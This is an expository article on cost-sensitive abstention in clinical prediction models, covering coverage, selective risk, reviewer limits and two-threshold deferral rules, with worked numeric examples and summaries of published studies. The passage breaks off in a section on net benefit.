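# Cost-sensitive abstention in clinical prediction: coverage, risk on retained cases and limits on human review

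## What does it mean for a clinical model to abstain?

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient, such as blood tests or an X-ray, and returns the probability that the patient has a given disease or will develop it. Most of these models return an answer for every patient, but some can abstain, which means they withhold their answer. A model defers when it abstains and passes the case to a human reviewer, usually a clinician, who then decides.

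Physicians faced with an unusual patient ask a colleague, and Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued in *Second opinion needed* that medical models need a comparable way to answer "I don't know". They pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to do this. Some newer models do. In *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025) built models that detect sepsis, a life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection, from routine blood counts, and tested them on patients from five Italian hospitals. For the versions that abstain on doubtful patients, they reported how many patients received an answer and how good the answers were for those patients alone.

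Coverage and risk on retained cases are not enough to tell whether abstention leaves a hospital better off. A model can raise its accuracy by answering only the easy cases, but clinicians then have to find time for the rest. A missed disease also usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

### The parts of the system

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) divide an abstaining system into a classifier, a confidence score and a threshold. A system that defers also includes a reviewer, who handles the cases on which the model abstains.

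The classifier outputs a probability of disease, *p*, and a cutoff turns it into a label. With a cutoff of 0.5, a patient with *p* = 0.68 gets the label "diseased" and a patient with *p* = 0.08 gets the label "healthy".

The confidence score ranks these labels from most to least trustworthy. A simple choice is the probability that the classifier assigns to its own label, which is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The patient at 0.08 is then labelled "healthy" with confidence 0.92, and a patient at 0.40 with confidence 0.60. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used the neural-network form of this score in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They needed it only to rank cases correctly, so the scores did not have to be true probabilities.

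The model answers every case whose confidence score reaches the threshold and abstains on the others. With only two labels, a confidence threshold is equivalent to two cutoffs on the predicted probability of disease. At a threshold of 0.65, the model answers "healthy" when that probability is 0.35 or lower, answers "diseased" when it is 0.65 or higher, and abstains in between. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) fitted two such cutoffs, which need not be symmetric around 0.5, to the output of an existing model.

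The reviewer may have information that the model lacks, such as the result of a physical examination. The reviewer may also be wrong.

Calibration also matters for computing expected costs. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 8 in 100 patients given a probability of 0.08 have the disease. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. If a programming error halved every probability, the order of patients would stay the same, but every expected cost computed from those probabilities would be wrong.

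### Errors, costs and a worked example

A classifier for one disease can make two kinds of error. It produces a false negative when it labels a diseased patient healthy, and a false positive when it labels a healthy patient diseased. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model labels diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it labels healthy. Accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

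In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a calibrated model sorts all 1,000 into four groups. Costs are measured in units of one false alarm. A missed disease costs 20 and a review costs 0.5. The cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed disease divided by the cost of a false alarm, is therefore 20. In the basic version, the reviewer is always right, so a reviewed case costs only 0.5. The table shows the result with a cutoff of 0.5 and no cases reviewed.

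| Group | Patients | Probability of disease | Diseased | Automatic label | Confidence | Missed diseases | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.01 | 6 | healthy | 0.99 | 6 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 250 | 0.08 | 20 | healthy | 0.92 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| C | 100 | 0.40 | 40 | healthy | 0.60 | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| D | 50 | 0.68 | 34 | diseased | 0.68 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 | | | 66 | 16 | 1,336 |

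The clinical cost is the weighted sum of missed diseases, false alarms and reviews over all patients:

$$\text{clinical cost} = 20 \times 66 + 1 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1{,}336$$

The model makes 82 errors in 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 91.8%. Its specificity is 98.2% (884 of 900 healthy patients), but its sensitivity is only 34%. Labeling all 1,000 patients as diseased would be only 10% accurate, but its total cost would be 900, a third less than the model's. The model's high accuracy comes from the 900 healthy patients. Its cutoff of 0.5 weights false positives and false negatives equally, but with these costs a much lower cutoff would minimize the total cost.

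The costs are assumed values. They follow the form used in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), which assigns separate costs to a missed case, a false alarm and a review, and none to a correct automatic decision.

### Coverage, selective risk and the deferral budget

Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides itself. Those cases are the retained cases, and the share that goes to reviewers, 1 minus coverage, is the deferral rate. Selective risk is the average loss over the retained cases only. For *N* patients, let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the model retains patient *i* and 0 if it defers, and let ℓᵢ be the loss from the automatic label. Then

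$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i\, a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i}$$

The loss can be any function that suits the task. Most papers set it to 1 for any error and 0 otherwise, so selective risk is the error rate on retained cases.

Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.65. Group C, at 0.60, falls below it and goes to a clinician. The model retains 900 patients, so coverage is 0.9. It makes 42 errors on them (26 missed diseases and 16 false alarms), which gives a selective risk of 42/900, or 4.7%. Accuracy rises from 91.8% on all patients to 95.3% on retained cases, although the model has not changed.

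Traub and colleagues add a second quantity, generalized risk, which divides the same loss by the total number of cases instead of the number retained. Here it is 42/1,000, or 4.2%. A patient who has just received an automatic "healthy" result needs the selective risk, which is the chance that an answer the system let through is wrong. Generalized risk is more useful for judging the whole system because it measures how often incoming patients end up with an undetected error.

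A developer can also choose the coverage first and derive the threshold from it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer scores a set of cases held back from training and, for a coverage of 90%, sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of the confidence scores. Repeating this for every level of coverage gives a curve of risk against coverage.

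When all errors count equally, neither risk distinguishes missed abnormal cases from false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* evaluated models that interpret endoscopy images. On one gastrointestinal test, accuracy rose from 0.683 to 0.852 when the model kept only the quarter of cases in which it was most confident. Specificity on those cases was 0.985, but sensitivity was 0.611, so the model still missed almost four in ten of the abnormal cases it kept.

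"Coverage" has a second meaning in conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of one. There it means the share of cases whose true label is in the set. The term "set coverage" distinguishes this meaning from the first.

The deferral budget is the largest number or share of cases that reviewers can take in a stated period. A clinic whose staff can review 100 of the 1,000 patients has a budget of 100, or 10%. Deferring group C would use the whole budget, while deferring group B, with 250 patients, would require two and a half times the budget. Each period, site or reviewer for which deferrals exceed the budget counts as a budget violation. A fixed review cost of 0.5 is a simplification because, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes, limited capacity makes the cost of a deferral depend on the state of the system. Deferring a case costs more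 when the reviewer has a long queue than when the reviewer is idle.

### Three reasons to review a case

There are three easily confused reasons to send a case to a clinician. One is that the model is unsure, which is how people often describe abstention.

**The model is unsure.** In the example, confidence is lowest in group C (0.60), followed by D (0.68), B (0.92) and A (0.99). Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate two sources of uncertainty: ambiguity, where the available data do not let the model tell the classes apart, and novelty, where the patient is unlike anybody in the training data. A probability near 0.5 is a sign of ambiguity but a poor detector of novelty, because a model can also return an extreme probability for a novel patient. An estimate further from 0.5 can also be less stable. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions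 of a heart disease model on resampled data and compared their risk estimates for two patients. The average risks were fairly close, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. Kompa and colleagues would flag the second patient as needing more information.

A model may abstain because an error would be costly, even if it is unlikely. Labeling a patient in group B "healthy" is wrong 8 times in 100, and each error costs 20, so the expected cost is 1.6 per patient. Labeling a patient in group D "diseased" is wrong 32 times in 100, but each error costs 1, so the expected cost is 0.32. Ranked by expected cost, the groups are C (8), B (1.6), D (0.32) and A (0.2). A system that defers purely on confidence would send D to the clinician before B, even though the expected cost for B is five times as high.

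**The reviewer would do better.** A case can be both uncertain and costly and still not belong with the reviewer. Madras and colleagues imagine a skin cancer model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. Deferring those patients would add errors. The same can happen in group D. Singh and colleagues price a fallible reviewer at the review cost plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. If the reviewer errs in one case in ten, whether the patient is ill or healthy, a review in group D costs

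$$0.5 + 0.1 \times (0.68 \times 20 + 0.32 \times 1) \approx 1.89$$

against 0.32 for leaving the automatic label alone. Most patients in this group are ill, the model already labels all of them diseased, and the reviewer would wrongly send some of them home.

The expected saving of a review is the fall in expected clinical cost when a reviewer, rather than the model, decides a given case. It depends on all three considerations. For a patient in group C and a reviewer who is always right, the saving is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. For a patient in group D and the reviewer who errs one time in ten, it is negative.

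Comparing the model with the reviewer when deciding whether to abstain can reduce errors even where the model is better on average. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar, from photographs of the retina. Doctors were wrong on roughly 5.5% of cases and the algorithm on 4%. Dividing the cases between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on some 40% of the images, and its mistakes clustered in a small set that doctors could take over. Part of the gain came from using the doctors' time saved on easy images for extra readings of the hard ones, so the 3.5% does not measure what a single reviewer per deferred case would achieve. The error rates also count a missed disease and a false alarm equally.

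### From the reject option to learning to defer

Abstention is older than medical AI. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked on machines that read printed characters, which worn type and electrical noise often made illegible. Chow treated recognition as a statistical decision in which the machine could reject a character, and proposed either minimizing the expected cost, given a weight for each kind of outcome, or minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also by Chow, gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states the rule now known as Chow's rule, which is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. If an error costs 1 and a rejection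 costs *c*, that threshold is 1 − *c*.

Later researchers have pursued both of Chow's goals. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and defined coverage and risk as above. Research under that name mostly pursues the second goal. The designer either fixes the coverage and minimizes the selective risk, or fixes a tolerable risk and maximizes the coverage. Neither formulation includes what happens to the rejected cases.

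Learning to defer, a term that Madras and colleagues introduced, includes the reviewer's errors on those cases in the system's loss. Developers train the deferral rule on records of reviewers' decisions. Madras and colleagues proved that this objective reduces to the older one when the reviewer's loss is the same on every patient, as it is for a reviewer who is always right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors count equally, which is to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about that patient. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time in every group would therefore receive groups C and D, where the classifier is right 60% and 68% of the time, but not B. This rule maximizes accuracy, but when a missed disease is weighted at 20, the clinician should receive B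 instead of D.

Unlike selective classification, learning to defer also requires knowing how often the reviewer is right for each type of patient. The standard formulation assumes that this accuracy never changes, an assumption that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) singles out. Clinicians gain experience, tire and change jobs, so a rule fitted to last year's reviewers may be inaccurate for this year's.

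## When should a case go to a clinician if a missed disease costs more than a false alarm?

If the model is calibrated and the reviewer is always right, the answer depends only on the patient's probability of disease and on three costs. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of a missed disease, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and *c* the cost of a review. For a patient with probability of disease *p*, the expected cost of each possible action is

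$$\text{call healthy: } C_{FN}\,p \qquad \text{call diseased: } C_{FP}\,(1-p) \qquad \text{review: } c$$

The best action is the cheapest of the three. The total cost is a sum over patients, so picking the cheapest action for each one also minimizes the expected total, as long as clinicians have time for every case they receive. (When they do not, the cases have to be ranked.)

Calling the patient healthy is cheaper than a review when $C_{FN}\,p < c$, and calling the patient diseased is cheaper than a review when $C_{FP}(1-p) < c$. Solving each inequality for *p* gives two thresholds:

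$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{healthy} & \text{if } p < c/C_{FN} \\ \text{diseased} & \text{if } p > 1 - c/C_{FP} \\ \text{review} & \text{in between} \end{cases}$$

Chow's rule is the case in which both errors cost 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the thresholds for this case as *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of review. At a review cost of 0.2, the model classifies patients with a predicted probability of disease below 0.2 as healthy and those above 0.8 as diseased. If the cost of a missed disease rises from 1 to 20, the lower threshold falls to 0.01 but the upper one stays at 0.8, because each threshold depends on the cost of only one kind of error. Multiplying all three costs by the same number changes neither threshold, so a hospital needs only the relative costs, though even those are hard to establish.

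Medicine has a similar rule for ordering tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and order the test only in between. In a deferral system, the clinician's review takes the place of the test.

### When a review costs too much

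The two thresholds leave room for review only if the lower one is below the upper one, which requires

$$c < \frac{C_{FN}\,C_{FP}}{C_{FN}+C_{FP}}$$

The limit on review cost is the highest expected cost of an automatic decision when the model chooses the label with the lower expected cost. This maximum occurs at $p = C_{FP}/(C_{FN}+C_{FP})$, where both labels have the same expected cost. If a review costs more than the limit, no patient is worth reviewing.

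If a missed disease and a false alarm each cost 1, the limit on the cost of a review is 0.5. If a missed disease costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, the limit is 20/21, or about 0.95. However costly a missed disease becomes, the limit stays below the cost of a false alarm, because the model can call every doubtful patient diseased and risk only false alarms. A very high cost ratio therefore lowers the probability of disease at which the model should stop calling patients healthy, but it does not by itself justify expensive reviews.

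*Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) derives this limit from the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients the model labels diseased, for every possible cutoff. It extends the reject rule for two-class problems in Tortorella's *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*. When the condition fails, an ordinary classifier with one cutoff has the lowest cost.

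### The rule applied to the 1,000 patients

In the running example, a missed disease costs 20, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. If no review is available, the best cutoff is 1/21, or about 0.048, instead of 0.5. The model then labels groups B and C "diseased" instead of "healthy". It misses only the 6 diseased patients in group A but raises 306 false alarms, for a total cost of 426 instead of 1,336. Accuracy falls from 91.8% to 68.8%.

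With review, the thresholds are 0.5/20 = 0.025 and 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. The expected costs per patient are:

| Group | Patients | Probability of disease | Call healthy | Call diseased | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | healthy |
| B | 250 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 0.50 | review |
| C | 100 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | review |
| D | 50 | 0.68 | 13.60 | 0.32 | 0.50 | diseased |

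Clinicians review the 350 patients in groups B and C, so coverage is 65%. The total cost is 311: 120 for the misses in group A, 175 for the reviews and 16 for the false alarms in group D.

The new cutoff accounts for 910 of the total fall of 1,025, and review accounts for the other 115. Comparing a deferring system with a model at a cutoff of 0.5 can therefore credit clinicians with reductions that a better cutoff would have achieved without review.

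The same pattern appeared in a test outside medicine. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assumed a cost of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review by an expert who is always right. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no review, the average cost was about 2.6 per day. A cost-sensitive cutoff alone reduced it to 0.596, and the best policy with review reduced it to 0.416. The costs were illustrative, so the proportions would differ elsewhere, but clinical evaluations also need to compare review with a cost-sensitive cutoff alone.

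A single review cost can also be too simple. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derived the two thresholds for any set of costs, including review costs that differ between diseased and healthy patients. Suppose waiting for a clinician harms patients who are ill, so a review costs 1 for them and 0.5 for everyone else. The thresholds in the example become 0.026 and 0.33. Group B still goes to a clinician, but group C, at 0.40, does not, because a review there now costs 0.70 on average and calling the patient diseased costs 0.60. Hu's general version has six costs and only two thresholds, so many different sets of costs lead to the same decisions, and nobody can work out from a system's thresholds alone which set was used.

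### When the labels cannot change

So far the model has been free to relabel patients. A hospital may instead have a model whose labels it cannot alter, and its only choice is whether to accept a label or ask a clinician. Let *r* be the probability that the label is wrong. A wrong "healthy" is a missed disease and a wrong "diseased" is a false alarm, so the hospital should defer when

$$r > \frac{c}{C_{FN}} \;\text{ for a label of "healthy"}, \qquad r > \frac{c}{C_{FP}} \;\text{ for a label of "diseased"}$$

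Yu and colleagues used this form. With their costs, the tolerated error probability was 0.01 on days the model classified as safe and 0.333 on days it classified as too warm. In the running example, the limits are 0.025 and 0.5.

Fixing the labels at a cutoff of 0.5 doesn't change the result in the example. Groups B and C still go to clinicians, and the total cost is still 311. The two rules agree because every patient whose fixed label would be too optimistic, with a risk from 0.048 up to 0.5, goes to review instead. If a review costs 0.8, the rules give different results. The free rule then has thresholds of 0.04 and 0.2 and calls group C diseased, at a cost of 0.6 per patient. The hospital with fixed labels must either call group C healthy, at 8 per patient, or review it at 0.8, so it chooses review. Its total cost is 416, compared with 396 under the free rule. With fixed labels, review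 can also be worthwhile when it costs more than the limit of 0.95, because clinicians are then correcting a badly placed cutoff.

Whether the model can relabel patients also changes which of them gain most from a review. With fixed labels, a review saves 7.5 for a patient in group C and 1.1 for one in group B. If the model can relabel them, a review saves 0.10 in group C and 0.42 in group B, so group B gains most.

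### Why one confidence threshold is not enough

A single confidence threshold allows the same maximum error probability for both labels. With the example's costs, that maximum should be 0.025 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "diseased", so any single threshold is wrong for at least one label. A threshold high enough to send group B to a clinician also sends group D, where a review costs more than the false alarms it prevents.

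The table compares the options. The two confidence thresholds apply to labels made at a cutoff of 0.5.

| Policy | Groups reviewed | Coverage | Missed diseases | False alarms | Clinical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 0.5, no review | none | 100% | 66 | 16 | 1,336 |
| Confidence threshold 0.65 | C | 90% | 26 | 16 | 586 |
| Cutoff 1/21, no review | none | 100% | 6 | 306 | 426 |
| Confidence threshold 0.95 | B, C, D | 60% | 6 | 0 | 320 |
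| Thresholds 0.025 and 0.5 | B, C | 65% | 6 | 16 | 311 |

The best single confidence threshold comes within 9 units of the optimum because group D is small. If D had 500 patients instead of 50, the same threshold would send all 500 to review needlessly and end up 90 units above the optimum. A confidence threshold of 0.65, which looked reasonable by accuracy on retained cases, does worse than reviewing no cases and using a well-placed cutoff.

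Singh and colleagues overgeneralize when they argue that existing learning-to-defer methods assume either uncalibrated outputs or equal error costs. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier method, DeCCaF, that handles unequal error costs, several experts and limits on their workload.

### Three ways to state the problem

The derivation above needs a value for *c*, which many hospitals do not have. Pietraszek found in simulations that the assumed review cost strongly affected how many cases the classifier left undecided. Instead of assuming a cost, Pietraszek proposed limiting either the risk or the abstention rate, as in selective classification. Pietraszek suggested limiting risk for medical tests that must bring the cost of errors down to a chosen level, and limiting abstention where a human expert can handle only so many cases per hour.

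In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved that all three formulations have solutions of the same form. The classifier gives each case the label with the lowest expected loss. The system then retains the case if that loss is below a single threshold and rejects it if it is above. For cases exactly at the threshold, the system may need to choose at random, retaining each one with a fixed probability.

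One threshold is enough here because it applies to expected cost rather than confidence. In the example, the lowest expected cost of an automatic label is 0.92 in group B, 0.60 in C, 0.32 in D and 0.20 in A. Every formulation defers groups in that order, and they differ only in where they stop. Selective risk in the table weights each error by its cost.

| Formulation | What the designer sets | What the system optimizes | Setting in the example | Patients deferred | Threshold on expected cost |
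|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | review cost | lowest total cost | 0.5 | all of B and C | 0.50 |
| Bounded-improvement | highest selective risk | most coverage | 0.25 | all of B, about 24 of C | 0.60 |
| Bounded-abstention | lowest coverage | least selective risk | 90% | 100 of the 250 in B | 0.92 |

The last column shows the review cost that each setting implies. A designer who requires 90% coverage in effect assumes that a review costs 0.92, even if nobody has discussed that figure. The implied cost can also be too low. If the designer accepts coverage as low as 60%, the system defers group D as well, since that reduces the selective risk. Each of those reviews costs 0.5 and saves only 0.32, but a limit on risk or coverage doesn't check whether a review is worth its cost.

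The proof by Franc and colleagues holds for any loss the designer chooses, but that choice still affects which patients are deferred first. If every error counts as 1, all three formulations rank patients by confidence and defer D before B. The designer can avoid setting a review cost, but must still decide how bad a missed disease is relative to a false alarm.

Guan (2019) argued in *MOBA* that the costs of a misdiagnosis and of a missed diagnosis are usually unknown and can change over time, so the method doesn't require them to be specified. It sets separate limits on abstention for diseased and healthy cases, then searches for pairs of thresholds that keep both error rates low. It returns a set of pairs for which neither error rate can be lowered without raising the other. Someone still has to choose a pair, and that choice implies a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as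 one missed disease.

### An early biomedical test

Gandouz, Holzmann and Heider (2021), in *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making*, tested whether an abstention interval works better when it does not have to be centered on 0.5. They used three public datasets: 569 breast samples (37% malignant), 376 prostate patients, and 1,831 fetal heart rate recordings (9.6% abnormal). They trained a logistic regression on 40% or 50% of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

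They tried many intervals and kept the one with the highest value for the share of cases classified multiplied by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on those cases. The MCC measures agreement between predicted and true labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Symmetric intervals could extend up to 0.15 on either side of 0.5. Asymmetric intervals could also have their center shifted by up to 0.2.

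| Dataset | MCC, no abstention | MCC, symmetric | Rejected, symmetric | MCC, asymmetric | Rejected, asymmetric | Asymmetric interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.925 | 0.951 | 2.6% | 0.980 | 4.3% | 0.263–0.463 |
| Prostate | 0.483 | 0.556 | 12.6% | 0.540 | 7.0% | 0.427–0.467 |
| Fetal heart rate | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.4% | 0.987 | 0.8% | 0.252–0.432 |

All three asymmetric intervals lie below 0.5, so they cover patients whom the model would otherwise call healthy. A high cost for missed disease would also shift the review zone downward. But Gandouz and colleagues did not use costs, and the MCC does not weight a missed disease more heavily than a false alarm, so the downward shift is not evidence that the intervals would reduce clinical cost.

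The advantage over symmetric intervals is also less clear than the MCC suggests. In the breast and fetal datasets, the asymmetric interval rejected more cases, which by itself tends to raise the score on the remainder. In the prostate dataset, it rejected fewer and scored lower. The differences in rejections were small, at about six patients in the breast dataset and four recordings in the fetal one. When the training data contained equal numbers of cases and controls, the asymmetric interval did not have a higher MCC than the symmetric one on any dataset.

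Gandouz and colleagues chose the intervals on the same test data they used to report results, and they did no external validation. A search over both width and position can overfit a test set more easily than a search over width alone. The study is best read as an early demonstration that the position of the interval matters. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) returned to prostate cancer diagnosis with a method that produces a curve of risk against coverage instead of a single interval.

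### Small errors near a low threshold

The two-threshold rule treats predicted probabilities as the true ones, but it does not need every probability to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. With an upper threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether a patient's probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors matter when they move a patient's probability across a threshold, and a high cost ratio puts the lower threshold where very small errors can do this.

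In the example, the lower threshold is 0.025. If the model overestimates the risk in group A by two percentage points and outputs 0.03 instead of 0.01, all 600 patients in that group go to clinicians. Reviews rise from 350 to 950, and the cost rises from 311 to 491. If the model instead underestimates the risk in group B by six points and outputs 0.02 instead of 0.08, it classifies all 250 patients as healthy and misses 20 cases of disease, which raises the cost from 311 to 586. The same six-point error in group C, 0.34 instead of 0.40, does not change the decisions or the cost.

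*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple check for whether a model with one cutoff does better than treating everyone. The observed rate of disease among patients below the cutoff must be lower than the cutoff itself. A model that underestimates risk is most likely to fail this check at low cutoffs. In data on seriously ill hospital patients, a simple model based on age and blood pressure failed it at cutoffs between about 0.10 and 0.23.

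The same reasoning applies to the lower threshold of a system with review. Calling a group of patients healthy costs less than reviewing all of them only if fewer than $c/C_{FN}$ of them are diseased, which is 2.5% in the example. When group B is wrongly included, 26 of the 850 patients called healthy are diseased, or 3.1%, which is above the limit. The check is weak, though, because a low rate in a large group can hide a high rate in a smaller group within it. It also needs many patients, since even 6 cases among 600 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.2%.

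The river study shows how hard it is to estimate such small risks. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when the classifier would be wrong. Although this model ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, it sent 44.0% of days to review and cost 0.567 per day, while Chow's rule based on confidence sent 31.0% and cost 0.416. Days called safe went to review if their predicted error probability was above 0.01, but the model had only 1,195 days to learn from. At an error rate of 0.01, that many days would include only about 12 errors.

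Overall measures of calibration can miss miscalibration near the decision threshold or suggest it where there is none. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* reports a calibration slope of 1.36, where 1 is ideal, but observed event rates followed the predictions between predicted risks of 0 and 0.03. For a threshold in that range, the local agreement matters more than the overall slope.

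Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, proved a precise version of this for a single threshold. They measured usefulness by net benefit, which counts correctly treated patients and subtracts a weighted count of those treated needlessly. Among rescalings of a risk score that keep patients in the same order, one has the highest net benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold. They therefore recalibrated a heart disease score with extra weight on patients near the 7.5% risk at which American guidelines recommended statins. This gave a higher estimated net benefit than existing methods, but the result is less stable because patients far from the threshold contribute less to the fit. A system that defers has two thresholds and needs good calibration at both.

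Another remedy is to adjust the thresholds instead of the probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better even if all errors are equally serious. On optical and radar images of farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate they tried, up to 20%. However, they fitted the thresholds on the test images, which favors the method with more thresholds to fit. Pietraszek's method also adjusts the thresholds, choosing both cutoffs from an ROC curve, and needs the model only to rank patients correctly. But when few diseased patients have low scores, the curve is least reliable at the lower cutoff, where a mistake does the most harm.

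## Where do the clinical costs come from, and what if they are wrong?

The two-threshold rule needs a cost ratio and a review cost, and patient records contain neither. Somebody has to judge how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case of the disease. Researchers can ask clinicians or patients for that judgment, or estimate what each kind of error does to health and spending. In many published systems, though, the developers simply pick the numbers.

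### Asking clinicians and patients

Few clinicians could say offhand that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, but most could say how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, derive the ratio from that number. A urologist who would do at most 20 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer accepts 19 needless biopsies per cancer, and so should biopsy anyone whose risk is at least 5%. At this threshold probability, $p_t$, acting and waiting have the same expected cost, which gives the cost ratio:

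$$C_{FN}\,p_t = C_{FP}\,(1-p_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-p_t}{p_t}$$

A 10% threshold implies a ratio of 9, and a 20% threshold implies a ratio of 4. The ratio of 20 in the running example fits a clinician who would treat 21 patients to catch one case.

In the same paper, a urologist explains which thresholds make sense. The urologist uses a threshold of about 10%, but says some colleagues might biopsy at 6% or 7%. In the urologist's view, nobody should biopsy below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Older patients, or those who dislike medical procedures, might wait until 15%, and few would refuse a biopsy above 20%. The limits of 5% and 20% correspond to ratios of 19 and 4, a nearly fivefold spread for one decision in one specialty.

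Some of these arguments rely on current practice rather than harm. The urologist also notes that 5% is roughly the rate of aggressive cancer among 70-year-olds, and that urologists do not biopsy almost all of them. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* similarly justifies its thresholds of 5% to 20% as being above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. This reasoning assumes that doctors already strike the right balance. If a precaution were worth taking for every patient, the right threshold would be below the usual rate.

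Patients can also supply the threshold. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, describe a man who would choose a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below. He therefore regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. They guess that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, which implies ratios from 9 to 1.5. These ratios are lower than the urologist's, but they cover any prostate cancer, and missing a low-grade tumor does much less harm than missing an aggressive one. A ratio applies only to the definition of disease for which it was chosen.

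Patients also weigh the costs differently. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, contrast a parent of school-age children, who wants to find any lethal cancer early, with a patient who dislikes invasive procedures. A deferral system with one cost ratio treats both alike. Decision curve analysis also assumes that people act on the thresholds they state, but an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low.

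### Estimating the costs from outcomes

The harm of a missed disease depends on what treatment would have achieved. The 2019 guide gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack and the drug lowers heart attack risk by a tenth, treatment is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 10%. If the drug lowers the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5% and the cost ratio rises from 9 to 19, although a heart attack is no worse. A hospital that adopts a better treatment should therefore revisit its deferral thresholds.

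Health economists often measure such harms in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a missed disease loses 0.1 QALY and a false alarm loses 0.005, which gives a cost ratio of 20. To include the cost of a clinician's time, the hospital must also put a price on a QALY. At $50,000 per QALY, a false alarm costs $250, so a review that takes $125 of staff time has a review cost of 0.5. These invented figures reproduce the costs in the running example. At $100,000 per QALY, the cost ratio stays at 20 but the review cost falls to 0.25, and reviewing group D becomes worthwhile. Full analyses of this kind are rare. The 2008 paper suggests this is because they need data on costs and harms that a study of a model's accuracy does not collect.

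### Net benefit and the price of a review

Vickers and Elkin built an evaluation method on threshold probabilities in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Its measure is net benefit, in which the odds at the threshold set the weight of a false positive (FP) against a true positive (TP):

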